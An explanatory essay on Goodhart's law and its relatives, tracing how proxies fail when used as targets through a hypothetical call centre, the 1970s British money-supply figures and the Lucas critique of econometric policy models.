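# Goodhart's law and its relatives: how proxies fail when they are used as targets

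## Proxies, targets and the statements made about them

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it to try to control something. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made a half-joking remark to that effect about money supply figures in 1975. Robert Lucas made a similar claim about economic models, Donald Campbell about government statistics on social life, and Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of universities. Since 2018 several authors have stated the claim mathematically, and people who train AI systems to earn a numerical reward run into a version of it.

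The claims matter because many decisions rest on proxies. A school that wants its pupils to learn looks at their test scores, and an investor who wants to know whether a borrower will repay looks at a bond rating. Both examples come from David Manheim's *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* (2016), which gives three reasons why people measure things: their intuition is fallible, they cannot always trust each other, and the systems they run are too complex to take in whole. Manheim thinks the world has mostly improved where measurement has spread, though he offers this as an impression, without data. The trouble starts when someone acts on the number. He writes that a bond rating is only a measure of default risk until somebody uses it to decide how much capital a bank must hold.

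### The terms, with a call centre as the example

A company runs a telephone help line and wants its agents to solve callers' problems. The *goal*, written G, is what someone actually wants, which here is the number of problems an agent solves in an hour. To measure G, someone would have to ring each caller a week later and ask. The telephone system does count closed calls, so the managers use calls closed per hour instead. This is a *proxy*, written M, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal. The *discrepancy* is the difference between the two, M − G. If every solved problem takes one call, the discrepancy is the number of calls an agent closes in an hour without solving a problem.

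Once a month the managers print the average in a report to the board. The proxy now also serves as an *indicator*, a published or recorded number meant to show the state of some social activity. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* gives a strict definition, a set of statistics that can stand in for something not directly measurable, and warns that people often use the word for any data on social conditions. Not every proxy is an indicator. A coach who picks basketball players by height is using height as a proxy for skill, but he doesn't publish the measurements.

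Agents have little reason to care about the figure until the company promises a bonus to everyone who averages ten closed calls an hour. Calls closed per hour then becomes a *target*, which is a value or direction that someone tells, pays or trains others to pursue. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly behaviour or selection pushes towards high values of the proxy. The threat of dismissal exerts much more of it than a league table on the wall. The definition includes selection because a manager who promotes whoever has the highest figure is also applying pressure, even if no agent ever hears of the rule.

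In a hypothetical example, an agent closes six calls an hour and solves five problems before the bonus is introduced, so the discrepancy is one. Afterwards, she transfers hard calls to another department, cuts conversations short and tells people to ring back if the fault persists. Some do, which gives the agents more calls to close. She now closes ten calls an hour and solves four problems. The board sees output rise by two thirds, but callers get a fifth less help and the discrepancy has grown from one to six.

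A larger discrepancy does not always mean harm, however, because the goal can improve even as the proxy moves further from it. If the same agent had skipped the small talk and gone from six closed calls to eight, and from five solved problems to six, the discrepancy would have doubled, but the callers would still have been better off.

The managers may have trusted the proxy because they rang back a sample of callers the year before and found that agents who closed more calls also solved more problems. That is a *statistical regularity*, a relation between two quantities in past data, whatever its cause. The relation may have been real, but perhaps it arose because some agents knew the products well, which made them both quick and helpful, and a bonus for closing calls does not teach anyone the products. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) makes the point that such regularities need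 not be spurious, but that they depend heavily on the institutions of the period the data come from.

Other regularities hold up. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, a blog essay on metrics, quotes the economics writer Noah Smith on hand-washing and infectious disease. Governments have used laws to encourage food workers to wash their hands and have had schools teach the habit, and Smith observes that more washing is still correlated with less disease. Presumably the correlation survives because hand-washing itself prevents infection, whereas a call can be closed without solving the problem.

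Even "goal" is a simplification, because the company may also want low wage costs and customers who renew their contracts, and these aims can conflict. Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Goodhart and Campbell both assumed a goal that is coherent and that somebody understands. His counterexample is education, which people want to produce satisfied lives, employable workers, curious minds and informed citizens. It is hard to see how one number could rise with all of them.

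The call centre is made up, but observers had described offices much like it well before 1975. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, draws on the sociologist Peter Blau's research into how productivity standards affected work in government offices. When managers at an employment office judged staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick interviews that did little good. The number of people placed in jobs was a measure closer to the office's purpose, but under it staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a tactic known as "creaming".

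Campbell also cites V. F. Ridgway's pessimistic 1956 essay on the harmful effects of performance measures. Ridgway doubted that using several imperfect measures together would ease the problem, though many people, including Campbell, assumed it would. Jerome Ravetz's 1971 study of science, *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems*, discusses tasks with complex or subtle goals, where the skilled people who do the work can serve their own ends at the expense of the task.

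### Four statements

In 1975, Goodhart, then an economist advising the Bank of England, spoke at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. Central banks had been using the relation between the quantity of money and people's incomes to guide policy, and in many countries that relation had just broken down. His remark, as he repeats it in his short memoir *Goodhart's law* (2018), was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Whither Now?* (1997), he calls it a jocular footnote and finds it slightly odd that his public reputation should rest on it.

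In 1976, the American economist Lucas asked what a government planning a new policy can learn from an econometric model, a set of equations that economists fit to past data. The equations reflect decisions that people made under the old policy, and people decide differently when their circumstances change. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* quotes his conclusion that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

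Campbell came from social psychology, and by 1976 he was working on what Americans called evaluation research, which tries to find out whether a social programme has had any effect. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added that it will be more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He counted these as two laws, called them pessimistic, and said they held at least for the United States. He thought the problem might be universal, since writers on Soviet industry had described similar harm from production goals.

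*'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) discusses the "audit explosion", the spread of procedures for evaluating performance. Strathern, a social anthropologist at Cambridge, was concerned with audits of British universities, which examined the institutions' arrangements for providing education more than the education itself. Her statement is the shortest of the four: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

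That last sentence is the one most people know, usually as Goodhart's law, but the wording is Strathern's. Goodhart credits her with it in *Goodhart’s law*, as a restatement of the same concept, and Manheim treats it as a later paraphrase of something Goodhart and Campbell had both identified. She was not working from Goodhart's text alone, since Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, had already stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Manheim's 2016 essay changes "target" to "metric" in Strathern's sentence.

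Confusing the two sentences matters because they are about different things. Goodhart's is about a regularity, which is a relation between two quantities, such as calls closed and problems solved, while Strathern's is about a measure, which is a single quantity. Someone who reads Strathern's sentence as Goodhart's will look for a faulty number, when Goodhart's complaint was about a relation that had stopped holding.

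### Three questions about how a proxy fails

All four statements predict that something will go wrong, but they leave much of the mechanism unexplained. Comparing them means asking what exerts the pressure, what fails, and whether anyone has to be gaming the proxy.

In the call centre, the pressure comes from a bonus. It can also come from a central bank that tries to steer the economy by one figure, or from a policy change that attaches no reward to any number but gives people new circumstances to adapt to. The pressure also acts on the authorities who set targets. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart notes that they often want to show that they have met their target, and may ignore manipulation they notice. A call-centre manager whose own bonus depends on the average has little reason to investigate the transferred calls.

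At least four things can fail when a proxy becomes a target. A prediction can fail, as when the managers estimate from last year's data that ten closed calls will mean about eight solved problems, and they get four. The number can be wrong, if agents log calls they dropped as closed. The activity can get worse, if agents rush conversations that used to help people. And the goal can be replaced, if managers stop thinking about callers and come to want closed calls for their own sake. Management researchers call this last failure surrogation, which Manheim describes as forgetting that measures are imperfect proxies and treating them as identical to the goals.

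These failures often occur together, but either can occur alone. An agent who pads her log makes the number inaccurate, but she may still talk to callers exactly as before. In another office, every log entry may be accurate while the service gets steadily worse, and an auditor who checked only the records would find nothing wrong.

*Gaming* means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal. Padding the log and hanging up on a difficult caller are both gaming. It is less clear whether the term fits an agent who sincerely believes that the company wants short calls, since the company has said so and is paying for them. The people in Lucas's argument are even further from cheating. They respond sensibly to a new policy, and the economist's equations fail as a result.

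A proxy can fail even when nobody changes their behavior in response to it. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but Manheim observes that among very tall people, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest, so a coach who picks by height alone will usually miss them. His other example is a college that admits students on their school grades. Grades correlate with success at college, but of two otherwise similar pupils, the one who takes easier classes will get higher grades, so the college will tend to prefer that pupil. A rule against cheating would not fix this, because it happens even if no pupil has ever chosen a class with admission in mind.

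## Goodhart's remark: money-supply figures in 1970s Britain

In Britain in the early 1970s, banks and their customers began doing new things, and within months the money-supply figures stopped moving as economists at the Bank of England expected. Goodhart was one of those economists, and his remark came out of that experience. The case differs from that of a pupil who likes easy classes, who spoils a college's proxy without doing anything new.

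The goals of policy included growth, employment and stable prices. A central bank cannot set any of these directly, so the Bank wanted an intermediate quantity that it could both watch and influence, and it turned to the money stock. The narrow measure, M1, covers cash and the bank deposits that people can spend at once. The broad measure, M3, adds interest-bearing deposits that people leave with a bank for a time, and certificates of deposit, which are tradeable receipts for large deposits of this kind. Sterling M3, a later version, leaves out deposits in foreign currencies.

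### An equation for the demand for money

The "demand for money" is how much of their wealth people and companies choose to hold as money rather than in assets such as government bonds. They want to hold more money when prices or their incomes rise, and less when other assets pay better interest. Price's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1972), a Bank of England research paper, argued that the authorities needed some idea of how large these responses were.

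Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), a later Bank paper with the same main title, sets out the usual equation. Let M be the money stock, which is the proxy here, so the letter keeps its meaning. M* is the stock people would like to hold, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is an interest rate on competing assets. Then

ln M*ₜ = a₀ + a₁ ln Yₜ + a₂ ln Pₜ + a₃ ln(1 + rₜ),

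with a₁ positive and a₃ negative. People do not rearrange their finances overnight, so Hacche assumes that in each quarter they close a fixed share, 1 − γ, of the gap between the money they have and the money they want:

ln Mₜ − ln Mₜ₋₁ = (1 − γ)(ln M*ₜ − ln Mₜ₋₁).

Substituting the first line into the second gives M in terms of income, prices, interest rates and last quarter's money, all of which an economist can look up. Hacche fitted the equation to data from the end of 1963 to the autumn of 1971. For M3, γ was 0.64, so holders closed 36% of the gap in a quarter and about 83% of it in a year. Once they had finished adjusting, a 1% rise in real income went with a rise of about 0.45% in M3.

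A central bank cannot tell people how much money to hold, but it can move interest rates. If it has forecasts of income and prices, and trusts its estimated equation for money demand, it can work out which interest rate will make people want to hold its target amount. Wood, in *The Monetary Policy Decision Process in the United Kingdom*, describes this as the British authorities' first approach to controlling money. Price had concluded that such equations explained the past well enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy".

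Inflation gave the Bank of England another reason to watch the quantity of money. An interest rate of 8% is high if people expect prices to rise by 2% and low if they expect 10%, and nobody can observe what they expect. Gordon Richardson, then the Bank's governor, gave this reason in his 1978 lecture *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy*.

The regularity was never as solid as this suggests. Hacche compared his estimates with those in two earlier Bank papers, one by Price and one by Goodhart and Andrew Crockett. The long-run response of M3 to a 1% rise in real income ranged from slightly below zero to about 2.5%, depending on the paper and the interest rate used, though differences in data and method account for some of the spread. In Hacche's own M3 equation, the effect of income was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The interest-rate effect was statistically significant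 but small. A rise in the short-term rate from 7% to 7.7% would eventually have cut M3 by a little under 1%, so taking several points off money growth would have required a very large rise, even if the equation had held.

### The 1971 reform

Until 1971 the big high-street banks, known as clearing banks, ran a cartel that kept the interest rate on deposit accounts two percentage points below the Bank of England's official rate. The authorities also put ceilings on bank lending, so a bank that attracted more deposits could do little with them. Business drifted to smaller "secondary" banks and to lenders that were not banks.

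The Bank published its proposals for reform, *Competition and credit control*, in May 1971, and the new system was running by September. The clearing banks gave up their cartel and the Bank dropped the lending ceilings. All banks now had to hold certain liquid assets worth 12½% of their main deposits. According to Wood, the Bank also withdrew its unconditional promise to support the market in government bonds. The governor, Leslie O'Brien, said that the cost of credit should now determine who got it.

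The clearing banks started bidding against each other for "wholesale" deposits, the large sums that companies and institutions have to place, and issued certificates of deposit in their own names for the first time. The value of certificates held outside the banks and the public sector rose from about £420 million in the autumn of 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972. Richardson said that bankers used to base their lending on the deposits they had, but now agreed the loans first and then went to the wholesale market for whatever they were short of.

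The old equation failed because it assumed that when interest rates rose, people would move out of money and into something that paid better. But a bank that bids for deposits at market rates raises its own offer when other rates rise, so a company treasurer has much less reason to take the money elsewhere. The growth of M3 came to depend on gaps between rates, such as the gap between what banks paid on large deposits and what they charged for loans. The general level of rates, which the Bank had planned to use, mattered less.

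Sometimes that second gap turned negative. Banks linked their lending rates to a "base rate" that they were slow to raise, partly because of pressure from politicians, according to Wood. Suppose a large company could borrow at 8.5% while the wholesale market paid 9%. It could draw £1 million from its overdraft, deposit it with another bank and make £5,000 a year. Bank lending and M3 would both be £1 million higher, even though the company had bought and built nothing. People called this "round-tripping", and Hacche thought it caused sharp short-term movements in M3, but probably no lasting growth.

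### Ten quarters of forecasts

Hacche tested the pre-reform equations by using them to forecast each quarter from the end of 1971 to the start of 1974, based on the actual figures for income, prices, interest rates and the previous quarter's money. The M3 equation forecast too little growth in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of these, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which means roughly two percentage points or more in a single quarter. The equation for companies' holdings had an even larger error in its worst quarter, over 11% in the third quarter of 1973.

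The M1 equation remained fairly accurate, with only two large misses in the ten quarters. M1 grew by about 20% over the whole period, while M3 grew by about 75% and companies' holdings roughly doubled. This pattern is the best evidence that the bidding for deposits was responsible, because M1 contains no time deposits and companies hold most of the wholesale ones. The equation for personal holdings of M3 had intermediate accuracy and worked until early 1973.

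Hacche then refitted the M3 equation to data up to the end of 1972. Without a term for the interest that money itself could earn, the result made no sense, because the estimate of γ was above one, which implied that people moved ever further from the holdings they wanted. When he added the rate on certificates of deposit from late 1971 onwards, the equation fitted reasonably well, and its predictions were badly wrong in only one of the next five quarters. He was cautious about this result, since he had assumed that the rate had no effect before the reform, and five quarters is a short test.

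He also considered a rival explanation from M. J. Artis and M. K. Lewis, who thought the old equations were still right about how much money people wanted to hold, and that the authorities had simply created more. Hacche asked why no surplus had shown up in M1, and why companies with more money than they wanted were so keen to borrow from banks. These seem good objections. He concluded that it is unwise to rely on a stable demand for money when the rules for banks are changing. Goodhart would say something close to this the following year, but Hacche was talking about regulation.

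Taylor's *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money* went further. He fitted an equation for sterling M3 to data from 1964 to 1985, allowed for the interest on new high-interest chequing accounts, and found no sign of a break caused by the 1971 reform. His equation also forecast well over the twenty quarters from 1981 to 1985. If Taylor was right, the relation was stable all along, and earlier economists had left out a variable that hardly moved before banks began to compete. This would still have been little help in 1971, because nobody could have estimated the effect of accounts that did not yet exist.

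### The corset

By the autumn of 1973, M3 had been growing at about 26% a year for two years. The Bank of England raised its minimum lending rate from 7½% to 13% in the second half of the year, and in December it returned to direct control with the supplementary special deposits scheme, known as the corset. A bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a permitted rate had to place part of the excess with the Bank interest-free, which made bidding for deposits expensive.

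M3 growth fell to about 10% a year between 1974 and 1976. Richardson said it was hard to know how much of the slowdown in wholesale deposits was due to the scheme. Some of the borrowing the scheme discouraged continued in another form. A company could write a promise to pay £1 million in three months, have its bank guarantee the promise for a fee, and sell it to an investor who might otherwise have put £1 million on deposit. The investor got something nearly as safe and as easy to sell as a certificate of deposit. But the bank had made no loan and taken no deposit, so M3 was no higher. This is similar to the gaming in the call centre, except that the managers there wanted a high figure and the authorities wanted a low one.

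The last way around the corset opened in October 1979, when the government abolished exchange controls and banks could lend to British customers from offshore. Hotson (2010), an economist who joined the Bank in the late 1970s, laments in his memoir and history, *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, that his hard-won knowledge of the corset became useless almost overnight.

### The sentence and its source

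Two papers by Goodhart come from the Reserve Bank of Australia's 1975 conference in Sydney, and citations of the law are split between them. The better candidate for its source is *Problems of Monetary Management: The UK Experience*. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart names his 1984 book as the best place to find the sentence, and *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) cites page 96 of that book and connects the law with *Problems of Monetary Management*. The paper, as reprinted in Goodhart (1984), starts from the 1971 reform and the "troublesome" experience of running it, and uses British events to illustrate points that might apply in other countries. Young (2025) cites the other paper, *Monetary relationships: A view from Threadneedle Street*, in *goodharts law or duck shoving*, a blog post about surgical waiting lists.

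The wording also varies. Goodhart repeats the sentence about "any observed statistical regularity" in the abstract of Goodhart (2006), an article on inflation and monetary strategy in the euro area. In the version in *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*, a regularity that a government relies on "will collapse". In Goodhart's own sentence it only "will tend to collapse", which allows for exceptions.

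In *Goodhart's law*, his entry for the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking* (edited by Louis-Philippe Rochon and Sergio Rossi, and now in its second edition, 2025), Goodhart writes that he meant the sentence as "a humorous, throwaway line" and based it on "some limited empirical observation", without deeper analysis. Others took it more seriously, including Alec Chrystal and Paul Mizen, who wrote a history of the law and its meaning for monetary policy as chapter 8 of *Central Banking, Monetary Theory and Practice*, a 2003 volume of essays in Goodhart's honour.

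### Did the targets cause the breakdown?

Goodhart recalls that each country targeted the measure of money that had had the steadiest relation with national income, and that by 1975 this relation seemed to have broken down most severely for the measure it had chosen. This is a stronger claim than his original remark. He also quotes a line attributed to Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

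The dates make it doubtful that anyone could have seen this in 1975. According to Hotson, West Germany was the first country to publish a monetary target, in late 1974. The United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975, and Britain in 1976. Bouey could hardly have been talking about abandoning targets in the year his bank adopted them. Goodhart, writing decades later, seems to have conflated the events of the 1970s and early 1980s.

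Britain had private money-supply targets before it published any. Denis Healey, the chancellor who published the first one, wrote that the Treasury and the Bank of England had worked to undisclosed figures since 1973, and the Bank had meant to control money growth from the start of the 1971 reform. So officials intended to control M3 but did not put much pressure on it. Six of the eight large misses in Hacche's M3 forecasts came before the steep interest-rate rises of late 1973.

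Deregulation fits the timing much better. Canada is something like a separate test, because its Bank Act of 1967 broke up a similar cartel and removed limits on interest rates. Hacche reports that over the next two years Canadian money figures departed from past experience in much the same way as British figures later did. Canada had no published target that could explain the change.

The shocks of 1973–74 on Goodhart's list, including the oil shock, the jump in inflation and the boom and bust in property, came too late to explain why the M3 equation began to fail. Oil prices did not soar until the last quarter of 1973, and by then the equation had already made seven of its eight large errors. The shocks may have had more to do with the failure of the equation for personal holdings, which began only after early 1973, though Hacche suspected that households were just slower than companies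 to respond to the reform.

A chosen target may also disappoint because of chance. If officials compare several measures and choose the one that fitted past data best, some of that fit will have been luck, which will not carry over to new data. This would produce the pattern Goodhart remembered even if no bank or company reacted to the choice.

A narrower claim has good support. Economists had estimated a relation while controls restricted banks, and the authorities planned to rely on it, but the reform meant to let them do so removed the conditions that had produced the relation. Lucas soon made a general argument of this kind.

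### Sterling M3 under published targets

A better test of Goodhart's bolder claim would be a country that published a target and stuck with it. Britain published one every year from 1976. In April 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government announced a path for several years ahead, with sterling M3 growth falling from 7–11% in 1980–81 to 4–8% in 1983–84.

Money growth did not follow the path. In March 1981 the Bank reported that sterling M3 had risen by 18.5% in a year, while M1 had risen by 5.8%. The range for 1981–82 was 6–10%, and Wood gives the outcome as 15%. Sterling M3 grew within its range in 1982–83, but only after the chancellor had raised that range to 8–12%, three points above the original path. He set 7–11% for 1983–84 and 6–10% for 1984–85, and in his 1983 budget the government described the figures for later years as "illustrative". Published targets ended in 1987.

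Sterling M3 was a badly misleading guide to inflation in these years. Annual inflation peaked at 22% in May 1980, and the pound rose so far that British exporters suffered an unprecedented loss of competitiveness. Those signs pointed to very tight money, while sterling M3 pointed to loose money. Ministers in effect gave more weight to the other signs, and cut interest rates in July and November 1980 while sterling M3 was still above its target.

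Some of the overshoot came from the end of exchange controls and of the corset, which brought lending back into the banks' figures. High interest rates did not help much, since in the short run companies borrowed more in order to pay them. The authorities therefore turned to the accounting identity behind the number:

change in sterling M3 = public borrowing − public debt sold outside the banks + bank lending to the private sector + net flows from abroad − growth in banks' other liabilities.

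If the government sells more bonds than it needs to cover its borrowing, buyers pay out of their bank deposits and the measured money supply falls. The authorities, who had set the target, did this deliberately to act on the figure itself, and called it overfunding. Some people in the Bank of England doubted that it worked, and critics alleged that it gave company treasurers another chance to profit from round-tripping.

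Even so, the episode cannot show a regularity collapsing under a target, because little of the regularity was left. Richard Coghlan and Lesley Smith, economists at the Bank, looked for a simple equation for M3 in 1977 and reported internally that there was none. Hotson insists that British targets never rested on an equation and that their purpose was to restrain government spending. Wood found no official study showing that sterling M3 predicted inflation better than other measures. M1 had a steadier record, and Coghlan estimated an equation for it in *A transactions demand for money* (1978). The Bank proposed an M1 target in 1977, but the Treasury rejected it.

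M1 became a target alongside sterling M3 in 1982. Its equation failed at about the same time, and a Bank economist who updated it that year judged it "useless for policy". Hotson attributes this to structural changes, including the interest that banks had begun to pay on current accounts. As in 1971, competition between banks is enough to explain the failure, although the timing also suggests Goodhart's law.

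Goodhart still saw a use for targets. Hotson remembers him as the only senior official at the Bank who consistently argued for rules over discretion. Politicians nearly always wanted to put off raising interest rates, and Goodhart thought an annual target would make that harder. A target can discourage such delays even when the number it is based on is a poor predictor.

### Friedman's thermostat

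A regularity can also vanish because control has succeeded. The usual illustration is a thermostat, which economists associate with Milton Friedman. On cold days the boiler burns more gas, on mild days it burns less, and the house stays at 20 degrees. Someone who recorded gas use and indoor temperature for a year would find no correlation between them and might conclude that the boiler does not heat the house.

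In the simplest version,

outcome = policy + shock.

One extra unit of policy always raises the outcome by one unit. Suppose first that policymakers ignore the shocks and move policy about for unrelated reasons. If policy and shocks vary equally, the correlation between policy and outcome will be about 0.7. Now suppose they learn to see each shock coming and cancel it:

policy = −shock, so outcome = −shock + shock = 0.

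With shocks of +2, −1 and −1, policy is −2, +1 and +1, and the outcome is zero each time. Because the outcome never changes, it cannot be correlated with anything, including policy. Yet if the policymakers had set policy one unit lower in any of those periods, the outcome would have been one unit lower.

Real policymakers make mistakes. If policy = −shock + error, the outcome is the error. When the shocks are typically three times as large as the errors and unrelated to them, a regression of the outcome on policy gives an effect of 0.1, although the true effect is 1. If policymakers are too timid and cancel only half of each shock, policy is −½ × shock and the outcome is +½ × shock, so the two are perfectly negatively correlated. An economist who read that correlation as cause and effect would advise them to move policy in the wrong direction.

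The thermostat example fits the wording of Goodhart's sentence, since a statistical regularity has collapsed under pressure for control purposes. But nobody has gamed anything or even changed their habits, and the goal is still being met. M3 in 1971–73 was a different case, because a thermostat keeps the outcome flat and M3 grew by three quarters. The two cases would also differ if the control stopped. Without the thermostat, the house would get cold, and the link between gas and warmth would reappear as soon as someone turned the boiler up and down at random. If the Bank had stopped trying to steer M3, the banks would have gone on bidding for deposits, and the old equation would have stayed broken.

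## The Lucas critique: how a new policy changes the relation it relies on

The Bank of England's old money-demand equation described what people did under the banks' cartel, and it failed when the cartel ended. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the main equations in large economic models have the same weakness.

Economists used these models to forecast the next few quarters and to compare policies that no government had yet tried. Lucas praised the forecasts but wrote that simulations with such models "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the effects of different policies.

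### Parameters as summaries of decisions

Lucas starts from the framework that most of his colleagues used:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ).

Here y is the state of the economy, including incomes, prices and employment, x is the government's actions and other outside influences, and ε represents random shocks. F is the form of the equations, and θ (theta) is the list of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of an extra pound that households spend. To compare two tax policies, an economist puts two paths for x into the equations and keeps θ the same.

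Lucas's objection is that each number in θ summarises decisions, and people make decisions with an eye to the future. How much of a pay rise a household spends depends on whether it thinks the rise will last. He therefore supposes that policy follows a rule, and writes λ (lambda) for the numbers in that rule, such as how far the central bank raises interest rates when inflation goes up by one point. The economy then follows

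yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ).

The only new term is θ(λ), which makes the estimated parameters θ depend on the policy rule λ. A new rule changes both what the government does and how people respond. An economist who holds θ fixed will miss the change in people's responses.

The models' good forecasts are compatible with a changing θ. Lucas points out that forecasters did not really treat θ as fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and shifted an equation up or down after a run of errors in one direction. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a model in which θ drifts by a small random step each period. In that model, a forecast for next quarter can be accurate because θ will have changed little, but a simulation of the distant future is useless. A good forecasting record is therefore no evidence that a model can compare policies.

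### Inflation and output

Output and employment tend to be high when prices are rising fast. The relation between inflation and unemployment is called the Phillips curve, and Lucas's version uses output instead of unemployment. By the 1970s many economists had concluded that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation, and their models implied the same.

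Suppose that output, measured in per cent above or below its trend, follows

output = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Inflation has averaged 2% for years, and people expect 2%. An economist who knows nothing about expectations will find that past data fit

output = −1 + 0.5 × inflation.

At 6% inflation, this equation predicts output 2% above trend. A government that raises inflation to 6% may well get the extra 2% at first, while people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 6%, output returns to trend, because 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0. New data will then fit output = −3 + 0.5 × inflation. An official who re-estimates the equation and still wants the extra 2% will conclude that inflation has to be 10%. If people come to expect 10%, the next estimate will put the required inflation at 14%.

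The 0.5 is not a constant of nature either. In Lucas's model, each seller sees the price of her own product but not the general price level. If her price goes up, either demand for her product has risen, in which case she wants to produce more, or all prices have risen, in which case she doesn't. Her best guess is that the share of the rise that is special to her product is

variance of relative prices ÷ (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level),

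where the variance of the general level is measured around what people expected it to be. If the two variances are equal, the share is a half. A seller who would produce 1% more for each 1% rise in her relative price will then produce 0.5% more for each unexpected 1% rise in prices generally. If an erratic policy makes the variance of the general price level three times that of relative prices, the share drops to a quarter and the slope to 0.25. So a change of policy can alter the slope as well as the intercept.

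Economists had tried to test whether the gain from inflation was permanent by simulating a lasting rise in inflation in their estimated models. The gain persisted in the simulations, but Lucas showed that such a test cannot settle the question. Suppose 60% of any rise in inflation carries over into the next year, and people know it. Estimates from past data will then give a coefficient of 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.3 on last year's. These add up to 0.2, so a lasting rise of four points seems to raise output permanently by 0.8%, even though the true long-run gain is zero.

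### Consumption and investment

To model consumption, Lucas uses Friedman's theory that households spend a fixed share of their "permanent income", the steady income they think is equal in value to what they can expect to earn. They estimate it with an average of their past income that gives recent years more weight. John Muth had already shown under what conditions such an average is the best forecast.

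For example, a household might spend 90% of its permanent income and value a pound next year at 95p today. It forecasts its future income from a weighted average of its income so far, in which each year counts 60% as much as the year after. An economist who fits an equation to this household's past will predict that it spends £387 of an extra £1,000 in the first year. If the government has credibly promised £1,000 every year for ever, the household will spend £900 in the first year, far more than the equation predicts. If the government has announced a single payment, the household's permanent income rises by only £50 and it will spend £45 that year, far less than the equation predicts.

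If the £1,000 payment is permanent, the equation's forecasts eventually match actual spending. Lucas shows that some other payments cause lasting errors. If the payment grows at a steady rate, the forecast generally ends up too high or too low by a constant percentage. If payments are random and average zero, the equation forecasts average spending correctly but is permanently wrong about how much spending fluctuates.

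Lucas's investment example is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such policies by assuming that companies expect every tax change to be permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight a recession wants companies to see it as temporary, so that they buy equipment now rather than later.

Lucas takes a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%, so a £100 machine costs its owner £29 for a year's use. A permanent 10% credit saves only £2.90 of this, because the machine's resale value falls along with its price. If the credit will be gone next year, the company pays £90 now for a machine that will be worth £85 then. The year's use costs £17.60, a saving of £11.40. Companies also have a reason to delay buying when there is no credit but they suspect one is coming.

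With both effects included, a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one has about 4.5 times the effect that the permanent-change method gives. For a credit that comes and goes every other year, the ratio is about seven. Lucas thought slower adjustment would probably lower the 4.5 somewhat. He calculated these figures from a simple model and did not check them against what companies had done.

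Nobody cheats in any of these examples, and the statistics on prices, income and investment could be perfectly accurate. The argument also holds when the proxy is good, since a government might want exactly the output its statisticians measure.

### Autonomous relations

Lucas wrote that almost everything in his essay was already implicit in the work of Friedman, Muth and Frank Knight, and that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms.

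One of those founders, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, had discussed the matter in 1944, building on work by Ragnar Frisch. He called a relation "autonomous" to the extent that it continues to hold when other parts of the system change. His example was a car on a flat, dry road. Measurements would show a very close relation between how far the driver presses the accelerator and how fast the car goes. But that relation would change on a hill, or if a mechanic altered the engine. The laws of mechanics and combustion would still hold, so they are more autonomous. People try to forecast what the government will do, and Lucas gave this as a specific reason why relations in economics often lack autonomy.

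### Tests of the critique

Lucas's conclusion covers "any change in policy", but his argument does not establish how large the effects are in general. In the inflation example, a rise in average inflation from 2% to 2.1% would shift the intercept by 0.05, which is too small for any forecaster to notice.

In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's essay. They classified the articles by type, context of the citation and evidence offered. Almost none gave empirical support for the critique, which suggests that many economists cited the argument without testing it.

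They also describe a direct test of what econometricians call super-exogeneity. The economist takes two equations, one for people's behaviour and one for the policy variable they respond to. If the process behind the policy variable has clearly changed and the behavioural equation has not, then θ did not depend on λ, at least for that change. Ericsson and Irons apply the test to British money demand and conclude that it refutes the critique there, which agrees with Taylor's finding of a stable demand for sterling M3. They report that numerous studies of other relations reached the same conclusion.

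A test that finds no change is informative only if it would have detected a change had one occurred. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) ran the super-exogeneity test on a model economy in which the critique holds and has sizeable effects. In small samples, the test could not detect those effects.

The inflation example illustrates why. Suppose average inflation rises from 2% to 3%, which moves the true intercept from −1 to −1.5, and unrelated shocks typically push output two points up or down each quarter. With ten years of quarterly data on either side of the change, the standard error of the estimated shift is about 0.45, almost as large as the shift itself. An economist would need 32 years of data on either side for the shift to be twice its standard error, and few policies last that long. If average inflation had risen from 2% to 6%, ten years on either side would have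 been more than enough.

The result of a stability test depends on the size of past policy changes as well as the quality of the test. Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, starts from two findings that seem to contradict the critique. American monetary policy changed over several decades, yet equations that predict the economy from its own past values often passed tests of stability. He shows that plausible models with forward-looking people can produce both findings, because the policy changes were modest and such equations are not very sensitive to them. If Rudebusch is right, a central bank can keep using the equations for changes of the size it has made before. That would seriously qualify Lucas's claim of "no useful information".

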